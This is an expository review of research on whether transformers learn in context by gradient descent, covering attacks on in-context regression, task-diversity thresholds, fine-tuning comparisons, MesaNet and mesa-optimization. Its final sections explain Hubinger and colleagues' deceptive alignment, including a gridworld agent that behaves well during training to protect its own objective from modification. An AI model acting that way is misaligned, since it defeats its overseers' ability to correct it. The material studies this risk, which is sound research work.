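Anwar and colleagues prove that altering one example is enough to control a linear attention layer, both during and after the training that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett analysed. Their experiments used 20 dimensions and 40 examples. When they applied the calculated attacks to linear layers trained in practice, the squared distance from the attacker's target was near zero for every target tested. The same prompts caused large errors in GPT-2-style models, but the outputs were also far from the attacker's target, whatever the model's depth. By running gradient descent on the examples, they found other attacks that do work on these models, and changing one input vector was often enough.

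Attacks also transferred poorly between least squares and the GPT-2-style models. Their predictions under attack differed more when the attacker's target was further from the true answer. The gap was larger for attacks designed against the transformer, while attacks on least squares had similar effects on some of the models. So the networks seem to share some weaknesses with least squares and to have others that it lacks.

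Attacks also transferred poorly between large models that differed only in their random seed. They transferred well between models with three or six layers but less well as depth increased, although the models had similar accuracy on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn different algorithms from different seeds.

These results rule out a single gradient step for the GPT-2-style models and exact least squares on corrupted prompts, but they don't rule out an iterative method tuned to ordinary prompts. A method with fixed settings can diverge when an attacker inserts a very large input, as gradient descent did in the earlier example with inputs of 3. Models trained from two different seeds could learn the same iterative method with different settings, and so fail on different prompts. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the models differ in their algorithm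 or only in its parameters.

A test that changes only the labels avoids part of this ambiguity. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent, Newton's method and least squares all double their predictions if the labels double, and how fast they converge depends only on the inputs. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 20 examples in five dimensions, then changed the distribution of the labels but kept the spread of the inputs the same. The transformer generalized poorly compared with gradient descent. A convolution-based model from the same paper, applied repeatedly, had 10,000 times less error on the unfamiliar labels.

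No exact version of the three algorithms would fail in this way, but an approximate one might. For example, the multiplication in Akyürek and colleagues' construction works only for small numbers. The evidence supports the view that softmax networks approximate least squares or ridge regression over the range of prompts seen in training. Outside that range, these algorithms predict the network's output poorly.

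### How many tasks it takes to learn a general procedure

Most of the experiments so far gave every prompt a new task. The classification experiments in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, for example, used about 410 million different sets of classes, far too many to memorize. If tasks repeat, a network can instead store them in its weights and use the prompt only to recognize which one applies.

Raventós and colleagues tested when this happens. They drew $M$ weight vectors from a Gaussian in eight dimensions, and every training prompt used one of them with fresh inputs and noise of variance 0.25. The network had eight layers and predicted the label of each of up to 16 examples from those before it. The lowest training loss belongs to a predictor that knows all $M$ tasks:

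$$\hat w=\sum_{m=1}^M p_m\,w^{(m)},\qquad p_m\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\big(y_i-w^{(m)}\cdot x_i\big)^2\Big)$$

A memorizing predictor averages the stored weight vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt. Suppose the stored tasks have slopes of 1 and 3, and the prompt comes from a new task with slope 2.5. After ten examples with input 1 and label 2.5, the memorizing predictor's estimate of the slope settles at 3, while ridge regression gives 2.44.

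With up to 64 tasks, the trained network behaved like the memorizing predictor and failed on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more prompts per task made the network more like the memorizing predictor, while above the threshold it made the network more like ridge regression, even on the training tasks. The basic training run contained 128 million prompts, so near the threshold the network had seen each task thousands of times.

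Above the threshold, training converges on a general procedure that does not have the lowest possible training loss, because the memorizing predictor would do better on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues call the result "non-Bayesian" because the network departs from the best prediction for those tasks, though it stays close to the Bayesian answer for the Gaussian from which the tasks were drawn.

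The threshold depended on the network as well as the data. Penalizing large weights lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that network deeper or wider raised it. Doubling the dimension roughly doubled the threshold, up to 32 dimensions. The threshold therefore grew much more slowly than the number of stored tasks needed to cover all possible directions, which grows exponentially with the dimension.

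Bai and Huang can follow a related transition exactly in their one-layer model, because each direction in weight space approaches its final value at its own exponential rate, set by the training prompts. With ten prompts in ten dimensions, the training loss fell to nearly zero while the loss on new prompts rose. With 100 prompts, both losses fell. But every prompt in their model has its own task, so with few prompts the layer overfits the labels, as any linear regression with 110 parameters and ten data points would. This differs from memorizing tasks, where a model learns to recognize a task that reappears with new inputs.

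The directions in which training tasks vary matter as well as the number of tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) varies the number of distinct tasks and their covariance separately. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies linear attention trained on weight vectors from a few low-dimensional subspaces. It proves that the trained layer can generalize to any task in the combined span of those subspaces, including tasks that had zero probability in training, but not to tasks outside it. For example, training on tasks that all lie in one plane would not teach the layer regression in three dimensions, even with a million tasks. If no training task varies along some direction, any estimate along that direction can only add error, so training sets the layer's response there to zero.

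A similar transition occurs with discrete data. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained networks on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. It compared the networks with four Bayesian predictors. Two memorize the training chains and two generalize, and each type has one version that uses the frequencies of single states and one that uses the frequencies of pairs. With few chains, the networks first memorized using single-state frequencies and then gradually moved to pair frequencies. With many chains, they skipped memorization and switched abruptly to the generalizing predictor that uses pairs.

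### In-context learning that fades

A network that has learned to use its context can lose the ability with further training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer networks to label images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each prompt contained a query and eight labelled images, three of them from the query's class. A class always had the same label in training, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or memorize it.

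Singh and colleagues tested whether the network was using the context by giving it prompts that assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the classes at random, so the answer appeared nowhere else. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier work with the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps.

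Making the network deeper did not stop in-context learning from declining. Using more classes slowed the decline, as did making some classes much more common than others, unless the imbalance was so strong that in-context learning never appeared. A moderate penalty on large weights stopped the decline for as long as training ran. The paper concludes that copying from the context requires smaller weights than memorizing the labels.

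They also found evidence that the two strategies compete for space in the network. Wider networks kept their in-context learning for longer. When they trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve, extra width consistently helped memorization but not in-context learning. Extra width therefore seems to preserve in-context learning by reducing the competition.

In a simplified version of the task, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that networks end with a hybrid strategy rather than replacing one strategy with the other. They still use the labels in the prompt, but rely on associations stored in the weights to choose among them. The earlier strategy and the hybrid were both present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted towards the hybrid.

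The networks in these experiments classified by matching and didn't have to fit a model to their context. But Raventós and colleagues saw the same pattern in regression. Below the task threshold, a small network's predictions first approached those of ridge regression, then moved towards those of the memorizing predictor. Whether such a network appears to run a general regression algorithm therefore depends on when the researchers stop training.

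### Why the general solution comes first

Singh and colleagues suggest that memorization eventually replaces in-context learning because softmax attention never puts all its weight on the matching example, so copying that example's label leaves a small loss that memorized labels can remove. This explanation would apply to induction heads, but *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that in-context learning can also fade in settings without them. The paper explains both the fading and the task threshold as competition between memorizing and generalizing predictors.

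*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that in-context learning is a form of underfitting. On this view, the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorizing one. Training always moves towards the memorizing predictor but learns its simplest terms first, and those terms happen to work on new tasks.

A case with two tasks shows how this can happen. If the stored slopes are 1 and −1, the formula for the memorizing predictor becomes

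$$\hat w=\tanh\Big(\frac{b}{\sigma^2}\Big)=\frac{b}{\sigma^2}-\frac13\Big(\frac{b}{\sigma^2}\Big)^3+\dots,\qquad b=\sum_i y_ix_i$$

The first term is one gradient step from zero, with step size $1/\sigma^2$. The two slopes, 1 and −1, do not appear in it. The higher-order terms pull the estimate towards one of them. A network that had learned only the first term would look like an in-context optimizer, even though memorizing the two slopes would lower its training loss.

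This account fits the effects of network size and weight penalties on the task threshold, since small or heavily penalized networks have more trouble learning the complicated terms. It also explains how a network can generalize when its training loss rewards memorization. But *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* notes that even the best truncation usually falls short of the general solution, whereas the networks Raventós and colleagues trained above the threshold came very close to ridge regression.

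The long training runs also make it harder to explain the behaviour as underfitting. In the small network, the time at which predictions were closest to ridge regression grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks, up to about 1,000 tasks. By that rule, quadrupling the number of tasks should only double the time. Networks above the threshold were still moving towards ridge regression after two million steps, later than the rule predicts. If they were merely underfitting, something must have slowed memorization abruptly near the threshold. The learning rate shrank during each run, so these experiments can't show whether, at a constant learning rate, the networks would eventually have memorized their tasks.

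## Do pretrained language models learn in context by gradient descent?

The networks in the experiments so far learned mostly from synthetic data, such as random linear functions. Researchers have tested two versions of the claim that language models trained on natural text learn in context by gradient descent. In the first, examples in a prompt change the model's behaviour in the same way as fine-tuning (further training) on those examples would. In the second, the model fits a small internal model to the prompt, as in the hand-built constructions. Most of the evidence from language models concerns the first version, but the theory supports only the second.

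### Attention rewritten as a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued for the fine-tuning version. They begin with an identity. Suppose a prompt contains the tokens $x'_i$ of some worked examples, followed by the tokens $x_j$ of the query. Without the softmax, the attention output for a query vector $q$ is a sum over both groups:

$$\sum_j W_Vx_j\,(W_Kx_j\cdot q)+\sum_i W_Vx'_i\,(W_Kx'_i\cdot q)=(W_{\text{zero}}+\Delta W)\,q$$

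$$W_{\text{zero}}=\sum_j (W_Vx_j)(W_Kx_j)^\top,\qquad \Delta W=\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top$$

In a zero-shot prompt, which has no examples, the layer would apply the matrix $W_{\text{zero}}$ to $q$. Examples add $\Delta W$, which is a sum of products. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of products, each of an error signal and an input. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret the value vectors $W_Vx'_i$ as "meta-gradients", which the model computes in its forward pass and applies to itself through attention.

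This is the old equivalence between linear attention and fast weights, and it holds for any weights, including random ones. It doesn't require the value vectors to be errors. If an example has input 1 and label 2, a value vector of 2 moves the fitted slope from zero towards the right answer and a value vector of −2 moves it away, but the equivalence holds in both cases. The hand-built construction lowers a loss only because its value matrix computes the inner model's error.

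Restoring the softmax also breaks the clean separation. The attention weights must add up to one, so adding examples to the prompt reduces the attention on the query's own tokens and shrinks the zero-shot term. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complex way than their linear version. The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore depends on their experiments.

### How similar are prompting and fine-tuning?

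They compared the two on six text classification datasets using four measures, with GPT-style models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and prompts of up to 32 examples. To make the two more comparable, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and took one gradient step per example, in the order of the prompt.

| What the measure compares | Score, 1.3 billion | Score, 2.7 billion | Control |
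|---|---|---|---|
| Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, the share that prompting also corrected | 86% | 89% | None |
| Direction in which each method changes the attention outputs (cosine) | 0.19 | 0.23 | About 0 for random changes |
| Attention scores on the query's own tokens (cosine) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 for the model before fine-tuning |
| Ranking of the example tokens by attention (rank correlation) | 0.19 | 0.21 | About 0 for random weights |

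The first measure looks impressive mainly because prompting worked so well. On SST2, a set of film reviews, the smaller model classified 70.5% of reviews correctly without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. Prompting must therefore have corrected at least three quarters of the errors the model made without examples, so the measure would also have been high for a random selection of those errors. The measure also leaves out the many errors that prompting corrected and fine-tuning did not.

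The second measure has a technical flaw, which Deutch and colleagues identified. Dai and colleagues rescaled each attention output to length one before subtracting the zero-shot output. Let $z$ be the zero-shot output, and suppose prompting adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector $r'$, both $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. In high dimensions, such vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to $z$. The new outputs are then twice as long as $z$, so after rescaling, the two changes point along $r-z$ and $r'-z$. Their similarity is

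$$\frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\|r-z\|\,\|r'-z\|}=\frac{\|z\|^2}{2\|z\|\cdot 2\|z\|}=\frac14$$

So two changes with nothing in common can score 0.25, higher than either average in the table. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller model, removing the rescaling cut the average from 0.19 to 0.10.

They also revised the third measure to compare changes in attention scores, because similarity between the raw scores mostly reflects what the two settings shared before any learning. They then applied both measures to networks with random weights, which cannot have learned to optimize anything. Averaged over five datasets, the similarity of the output changes was about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained network. For the attention changes, it was 0.22 for the trained network and 0.15 for the untrained one, and most of that gap came from a single dataset. Both kinds of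 update use the same example tokens, which may be enough to produce some resemblance even in a random network.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that in a forward pass, what happens at one layer can depend only on the layers below it. Fine-tuning computes its gradients from the error at the model's final output, so the update to a layer also depends on every layer above it, a dependence that no forward pass could reproduce directly.

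They therefore tried a variant called layer-causal gradient descent. It converts each layer's output into a prediction of the next token, using the model's final output matrix, and updates the layer to reduce that prediction's error. No gradient passes between layers. The variant raised the average similarity to prompting from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention changes. These scores are still low, and the variant's larger gradients may explain part of the gain. Its updates also had little in common with those of ordinary fine-tuning, so the improvement does not support the original claim.

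### The weights of LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues use several lines of argument to challenge the claim that pretrained language models learn in context by gradient descent. They frame the claim as a hypothesis about every pretrained transformer and every well-defined task. They concede that this may be too strong, and that a more reasonable hypothesis might limit the tasks or the number of examples, but they keep the general version because nobody has specified the limits.

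Shen and colleagues first tested whether LLaMA's weights resemble the construction in von Oswald and colleagues' regression paper. In that construction, the key and query matrices copy the input and erase the label. Shen and colleagues set the width of both input and label to 4,096, the width of LLaMA-7B's token vectors. The key and query matrices would then each have about 67 million entries, of which 4,096 are ones and the rest, more than 99.99%, are zeros. The value matrix would be about 75% zeros. They counted the entries in LLaMA's matrices that fall below a small threshold and found far fewer than the construction requires.

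But the number of zeros depends on the coordinates in which the network happens to store its information. Suppose a token contains one number for the input and one for the label. The product $W_K^\top W_Q$ in the construction is the matrix on the left below. If the rest of the network stores the same two numbers along directions rotated by 45 degrees, the layer needs the matrix on the right to do exactly the same thing:

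$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

Three quarters of the entries on the left are zero, while none of those on the right are. The separate key and query matrices are even less constrained, because only their product affects the output. A fairer test would use properties that a rotation doesn't change, such as the eigenvalues of the product, which are 1 and 0 in both cases.

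The calculation also assumes that the optimizer uses the whole network. A token with both parts would contain 8,192 numbers, twice as many as LLaMA's vectors do. If a model did fit a small regression internally, it might use only a few heads and a small part of each vector, which would hardly affect an average over all layers.

Shen and colleagues followed GPT-J, an open language model, through a series of training checkpoints. Its in-context accuracy on news classification stayed about the same while its weights kept changing. They conclude that in-context learning must come from a whole family of weight settings, so a proof for one setting is not enough. It is fair to ask the theory to cover more than one setting. But many settings produce identical layers, so the changing weights do not show that the algorithm changed.

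### Does the order of the examples matter?

Ordinary full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's output. Shen and colleagues point out that equivalent algorithms must respond to reordering in the same way, so in-context learning cannot be equivalent to full-batch gradient descent. The argument is valid, and it applies whether gradient descent is supposed to update the whole language model or a model inside it.

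The argument does not apply to optimizers that process examples one at a time, because their result can depend on the order of the examples. Take two examples with input 1 and labels 2 and 4, and start from a slope of zero with step size 0.5. Learning from the label 2 first moves the slope to 1 and then to 2.5. Learning from the label 4 first moves it to 2, and the second example leaves it there. Deutch and colleagues made this point in reply to an early version of the argument, and noted that Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned sequentially.

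The theory of causal transformers also predicts sensitivity to the order of examples. Ding and colleagues proved that stacking the hand-built layer under a causal mask leads to online gradient descent, whose result depends on that order. The false pairs that small networks form between each label and the next input also change when the examples are reordered.

Shen and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news examples in ten orders and compared the spread in its output probabilities with the spread after fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent or Adam. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than either fine-tuning method. This counts against a close match with those fine-tuning runs, but sensitivity depends on the step size. In the two-example case, the final slopes differ by 0.5 with a step size of 0.5 and by 0.02 with a step size of 0.1.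 A sequential optimizer taking large steps on an internal model could therefore be more sensitive than either fine-tuning method.

### Comparing outputs with fine-tuned models

The main experiment in the paper compares the predictions of LLaMA-7B under prompting and fine-tuning on four classification datasets. Each prompt had one, two, four or eight examples. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same examples for 200 passes at four learning rates, computing the error only on the label. They measured accuracy, the overlap between the two sets of ten most probable next tokens, and how closely the probabilities of the shared tokens agreed.

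All three measures showed a clear gap. Reordering the examples in a prompt also changed the outputs less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning was generally less accurate than prompting with the same examples. With eight examples, its accuracy was 0.42 on the news dataset and 0.49 on SST2. It needed 512 to reach 0.69 and 0.75, which is comparable to prompting with far fewer. Shen and colleagues suggest that prompting lets a model recognize a task and use what it learned about it in pretraining. This is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's work on function-vector heads, whose outputs encode a task.

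The difference in how many examples each method needs is good evidence that prompting is not a version of this fine-tuning procedure. The overlap scores are weaker evidence. When Shen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes, most pairs also had little overlap, except for models at an early stage. All of those models were trained by gradient descent, so a low score can't show that two methods use different algorithms.

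They also tried to test the version with a small internal model. They fine-tuned only the value matrix of one middle or one deep layer, choosing that matrix because the construction stores the inner model's initial weights in it. These runs also differed from prompting. They acknowledge that searching every possible part of the network was infeasible.

Even with the right matrix, this would not be a direct test. In the construction, the inner loss is the squared error of a small linear model, and the updated weights never replace anything in the value matrix. Fine-tuning that matrix on the next-token loss follows a different gradient, which passes through all the later layers. Deutch and colleagues warn about this confusion, which arises because "gradient descent" refers to updates to quite different objects in the synthetic experiments and in the work of Dai and colleagues. A language model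 could fit a regression internally and still behave very differently from a fine-tuned copy of itself.

The evidence against implicit fine-tuning is therefore fairly strong, but these experiments leave the internal-model version largely untested. To test it, researchers need a task for which they can write down the candidate algorithms and look for their intermediate results.

### Hidden Markov sequences

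Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, chose such a task, predicting sequences generated by a hidden Markov model. In this kind of model, an unseen state changes at random from step to step, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. For example, a dealer might secretly switch between loaded dice and show only the rolls. To predict the next roll well, an observer has to learn how each die behaves and how often the dealer switches, and keep track of which die is probably in use.

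The Cornell group tested 12 pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. They used 75 settings with four hidden states, varying the randomness of the state changes, the randomness of the symbols and the number of different symbols. Each prompt was a sequence of up to 4,096 symbols. In most settings, the models' predictions approached those of an ideal observer who knows the true probabilities.

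They then compared these predictions with those of several known methods.

| Method | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Linear n-gram | Fits a linear rule to the last few symbols, by online gradient descent or ridge regression |
| Nonlinear n-gram | Fits a linear rule with a separate feature for every combination of the last few symbols |
| Spectral | Estimates the hidden dynamics from the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples |
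| Baum-Welch | Alternates between estimating the hidden states and re-estimating the probabilities |

No method matched the language models in all settings and at all sequence lengths. Dai and colleagues ruled out only Baum-Welch, because it predicted well from short sequences while the language models improved gradually. Baum-Welch is the most explicit optimizer in the table, since it repeatedly revises a full set of parameters to make the observed sequence more probable. But the researchers also gave it the number of hidden states, which the language models didn't have, and this may explain part of the difference.

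The paper proves that transformers can implement the other three methods in context, including several steps of gradient descent on an n-gram model. Like the earlier constructions, this proof shows only that such transformers exist. The paper also reports an experiment with a small transformer trained on one fixed hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. One layer with a single head was enough. The head attended mostly to recent symbols, and the output weights almost exactly matched the best linear rule for the last eight symbols.

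This clearly identifies a prediction rule, but the network didn't need to learn in context. As Dai and colleagues note, every training sequence came from the same source, so the network could store the rule in its weights. The small transformer therefore doesn't show how a pretrained model finds the rule for a new sequence.

### Information that a model contains but does not use

For the pretrained models, the Cornell group used both probes and interventions, mainly on Qwen-3-1.7B. For the probes, they reduced each layer's activations to their main directions of variation, then fitted a linear map from the reduced activations to a quantity that one of the candidate methods would compute. To test whether the model uses that quantity, they ran the model on one sequence and replaced part of its activation at the last position with information from another sequence. If the model relies on that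 information, its prediction should move towards the one that fits the other sequence.

The experiments covered two kinds of setting in detail. In the first, the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so good predictions require evidence from many steps. In the second, each symbol nearly reveals the state, so the latest symbol is almost enough to make a good prediction. In both settings, the predictions of a bigram rule, which uses only the latest symbol, were easy to read from the model's activations. Altering this information in the activations changed the output strongly in the second setting but had almost no effect in the first.

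Probing for the ideal observer's belief about the hidden state gave similar reason for caution. In the noisy setting, a probe could decode this belief from the first few layers, but replacing the entire activation there did not redirect the prediction. This may be because later layers can still collect information from earlier positions, which were not altered. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, probes recovered the belief well, but replacing the full activation had no effect at any depth tested. The probe results from the small networks of von Oswald and colleagues warrant the same caution, because no interventions accompanied them.

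Among the candidates, the n-gram quantities had the strongest effect on predictions across both settings. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations" and do not perform statistically optimal, iterative inference. Their evidence supports "finite-window" better than "gradient-descent-like". They altered the n-gram rule's scores for the next symbol, so the intervention shows that the model uses something close to those scores, but not how it fitted the rule. Gradient descent and ridge regression both belong to the n-gram class and can lead to similar scores.

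The probes could also read the fitted rule itself, with the lowest errors in early and late layers. Changing the stored rule would test in-context optimization more directly. If the model's predictions then changed as the new rule implies for every possible recent history, the model would be using a fitted internal model. The experiment shows only that probes can read the rule, and it used synthetic sequences with small alphabets, which are very different from ordinary text.

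### Building the optimizer into the network

Another line of work starts from the architecture. If transformers spend many layers approximating least squares, a layer that solves it exactly should be useful. von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer, called the mesa-layer, and proposed it as an additional test of their hypothesis. At each position it finds

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\;\frac12\sum_{t'\le t}\|v_{t'}-\Phi k_{t'}\|^2+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2$$

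and outputs $\hat\Phi_tq_t$. The keys are training inputs, the values are their targets and the query is the test input. With almost no penalty, one such layer continues the earlier sequence 1, 2, 4 correctly from the second element onwards, whereas the multi-layer construction only approaches those answers.

On all three kinds of synthetic sequence, a network with one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer outperformed the seven-layer softmax transformer. This is consistent with the proposed roles, in which the softmax layer pairs the tokens and the mesa-layer then solves the regression, but the test used data for which least squares is a good method.

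They also trained small language models on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. Every main model began with a softmax layer, and the later layers used softmax, linear attention or the mesa-layer. The mesa-layer beat linear attention in every comparison. It roughly matched softmax in two-layer models and came closer to softmax than linear attention did in four-layer models. The paper says these results are, strictly speaking, insufficient to establish mesa-optimization in standard transformers, though they suggest it "might be happening".

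The first mesa-layer processed each sequence one position at a time, which made training slow. It also could not train with forget gates, which let a layer give less weight to older tokens. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, solved both problems. Their version maintains two running sums:

$$G_t=\gamma_tG_{t-1}+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top,\qquad H_t=\gamma_tH_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tk_t^\top$$

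The gates $\gamma_t$ and $\beta_t$ control how much the layer forgets and how much it adds. The output is $G_t(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t$, where $\Lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The layer computes $(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t$ with the conjugate gradient method, a fast iterative solver for linear equations. With zero solver steps, the layer reduces to gated linear attention.

### Language modelling with MesaNet

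von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets with up to a billion parameters and compared them with transformers and several recurrent models, which keep a memory of fixed size. All the models had the same overall structure and training data, and each had its own tuned learning rate. At a billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, MesaNet predicted text better than the other purely recurrent models, apart from a hybrid that also contained mesa-layers. On average it matched the transformer.

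Models with similar averages had different strengths. Most of the recurrent models predicted better than the transformer early in a text and worse later on. MesaNet kept its advantage past the 512th token, but the transformer was better further into the sequence. On questions that require retrieving information from the prompt, MesaNet scored 41.8% and the transformer 52.3%. With many examples of word scrambling, MesaNet scored 10.1% and the transformer 7.0%, but the transformer was better at translation.

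Von Oswald and colleagues trained with 30 solver steps, but performance was about the same when the solver could stop once it was accurate enough, which took nine steps on average. In each layer, only one or two heads had equations that became harder to solve as the text grew longer. A few steps were enough for the others. On natural text, therefore, only a minority of heads seem to use the solver heavily, even when every head has one.

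### Does the improvement show what ordinary transformers learned?

A gain from adding an optimizer could equally mean that ordinary transformers already approximate the same computation, but less efficiently, or that they lack it altogether.

The comparison with linear attention is especially hard to interpret because the mesa-layer includes linear attention as a limiting case, so it can do everything linear attention can and more. An advantage over linear attention shows that solving least squares helps such networks predict text. Softmax layers have a different advantage, since they keep every past token available and can retrieve one precisely. If softmax layers were mainly approximating the mesa-layer, one might expect the two architectures to have similar strengths at each position in a text, but they don't. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a transformer could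 combine retrieval with regression.

Dai and colleagues had made a similar inference from a smaller change. They added a decaying sum of past value vectors to attention, by analogy with momentum in gradient descent. In a model with 350 million parameters, this reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.14 to 15.02 and raised average in-context accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%. They took these improvements as support for their account. But the added term also gives recent tokens more influence, and they note that this was already known to help language models.

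MesaNet also differs from a mesa-optimizer in the sense used here, because its designers build in the solver. Training determines only the keys, values, gates and penalties that define each regression problem. Von Oswald and colleagues write that training discovers the objectives "though not the optimizers themselves". The claim about language models requires training to produce the optimizer as well, so the evidence for it has to come from inside ordinary transformers.

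## Is this the kind of optimizer that alignment research is concerned with?

One-layer networks trained on regression prompts perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in their context, and deeper ones do something close to it. Even if language models do the same, that may not tell us much about their safety. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were worried about trained models that search for ways to achieve a goal, and a network that fits a line to its input doesn't obviously have a goal.

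### Why training might select an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues start from the idea that a system must rule out bad behaviour to perform well in an environment. They measure this work in bits, each of which halves the remaining options. The base optimizer can do the work in advance by tuning heuristics into the weights, or the trained model can do it separately in each situation.

Suppose there are $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend, and it costs $f(x)$ of them to produce a model that can do $x$ bits of search by itself. Training has to divide the remaining bits among all $N$ situations, whereas the model can apply its $x$ bits in full to the situation it is in. The best $x$ maximizes

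$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

For example, let $P$ be 10,000 and $f(x)=x^2$. With 10 situations, the best $x$ is 5, so the model's own search supplies 5 of the roughly 1,000 bits that each situation gets, and tuning supplies the rest. With 100 situations, search supplies 50 bits and tuning 75. With 200, search supplies all 100 bits. The advantage of producing a model that searches therefore grows with the variety of the environment.

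Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but the in-context learning experiments broadly fit it. Von Oswald and colleagues' networks inferred the hidden matrix from the context only when the matrix changed between sequences, and Raventós and colleagues' networks learned a general procedure only when they were trained on many tasks.

Their second argument is that training tends to favour models that are simple to describe, and a search procedure can be much shorter than a list of the behaviour it produces. For example, turn-by-turn directions through a long maze take more space than a general method for finding paths. A strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore produce a path-finder even if the training data contained only one maze. A penalty on computing time would instead favour stored heuristics, because they run faster than search.

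They also suggest that predicting people may require a model of how people pursue goals, and that a network could reuse this model for its own optimization. This applies most directly to language models, because they are trained mostly on text that people wrote.

The post *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* objects to the simplicity argument. In a programming language, an iterative optimizer is short because the program can loop. A standard transformer uses each weight matrix only once per forward pass, so it needs a separate copy of the procedure for every iteration. The post also argues, in a version of the reachability problem, that gradient descent is unlikely to coordinate all these copies. On this view, the 2022 regression result is not a counterexample, since it concerns a simplified one-layer network and a special kind of problem.

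The point about length is correct for transformers with separate layers, and it weakens the simplicity argument. The point about coordination is less convincing, because a linear attention layer is so close to a gradient step that each layer can improve the fit on its own. Von Oswald and colleagues' five-layer network had separate weights in each layer, and its predictions still came close to those of GD++. Text generation also provides a loop. Hubinger and colleagues listed the ability to save and recall intermediate results among the features that make mesa-optimization more likely.

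### The danger they drew from it

Hubinger and colleagues call a model pseudo-aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere. One of their examples is the maze agent that learned to reach red things. Another is a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well during training, but once in use it might find that the soil in a potted plant is a better source of dust. Making the mesa-objective agree with the base objective is the inner alignment problem.

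They expect such proxies to be common because a proxy is often easier to pursue than the real target. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but a child avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts. If the child cared only about having descendants, it would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

The worst case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only to protect a different objective. In one example, an agent moves around a small grid for five episodes. The base objective is to reach corner A, while the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training covers the first two episodes and changes the agent's objective if it goes to B in either of them. Its weights are fixed for the last three. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, its objective changes and it reaches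 B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the other three.

Hubinger and colleagues propose three necessary conditions for this behaviour. The mesa-objective must extend across parameter updates, so that it covers what later versions of the model do. The model must represent that training selects it for some base objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end.

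### Is the squared error explicitly represented?

Von Oswald and colleagues write in their regression paper that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", and alignment researchers soon argued online about whether the label fits. One of them, davidad, called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The researcher whose summary started the discussion agreed that this use of the term matches the 2019 definition, since gradient descent is an optimization algorithm and the squared error is an objective.

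The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disagreed. The definition requires an objective that is "explicitly represented within the system", and nostalgebraist distinguishes programs that can compute the derivative of any function they are given from programs that compute one fixed formula, which happens to be the derivative of some function. The transformers in the paper are of the second kind, so they can't be given a different loss to minimize. Without the requirement of explicit representation, nostalgebraist argues, any program counts as an optimizer, because its behaviour always maximizes some function.

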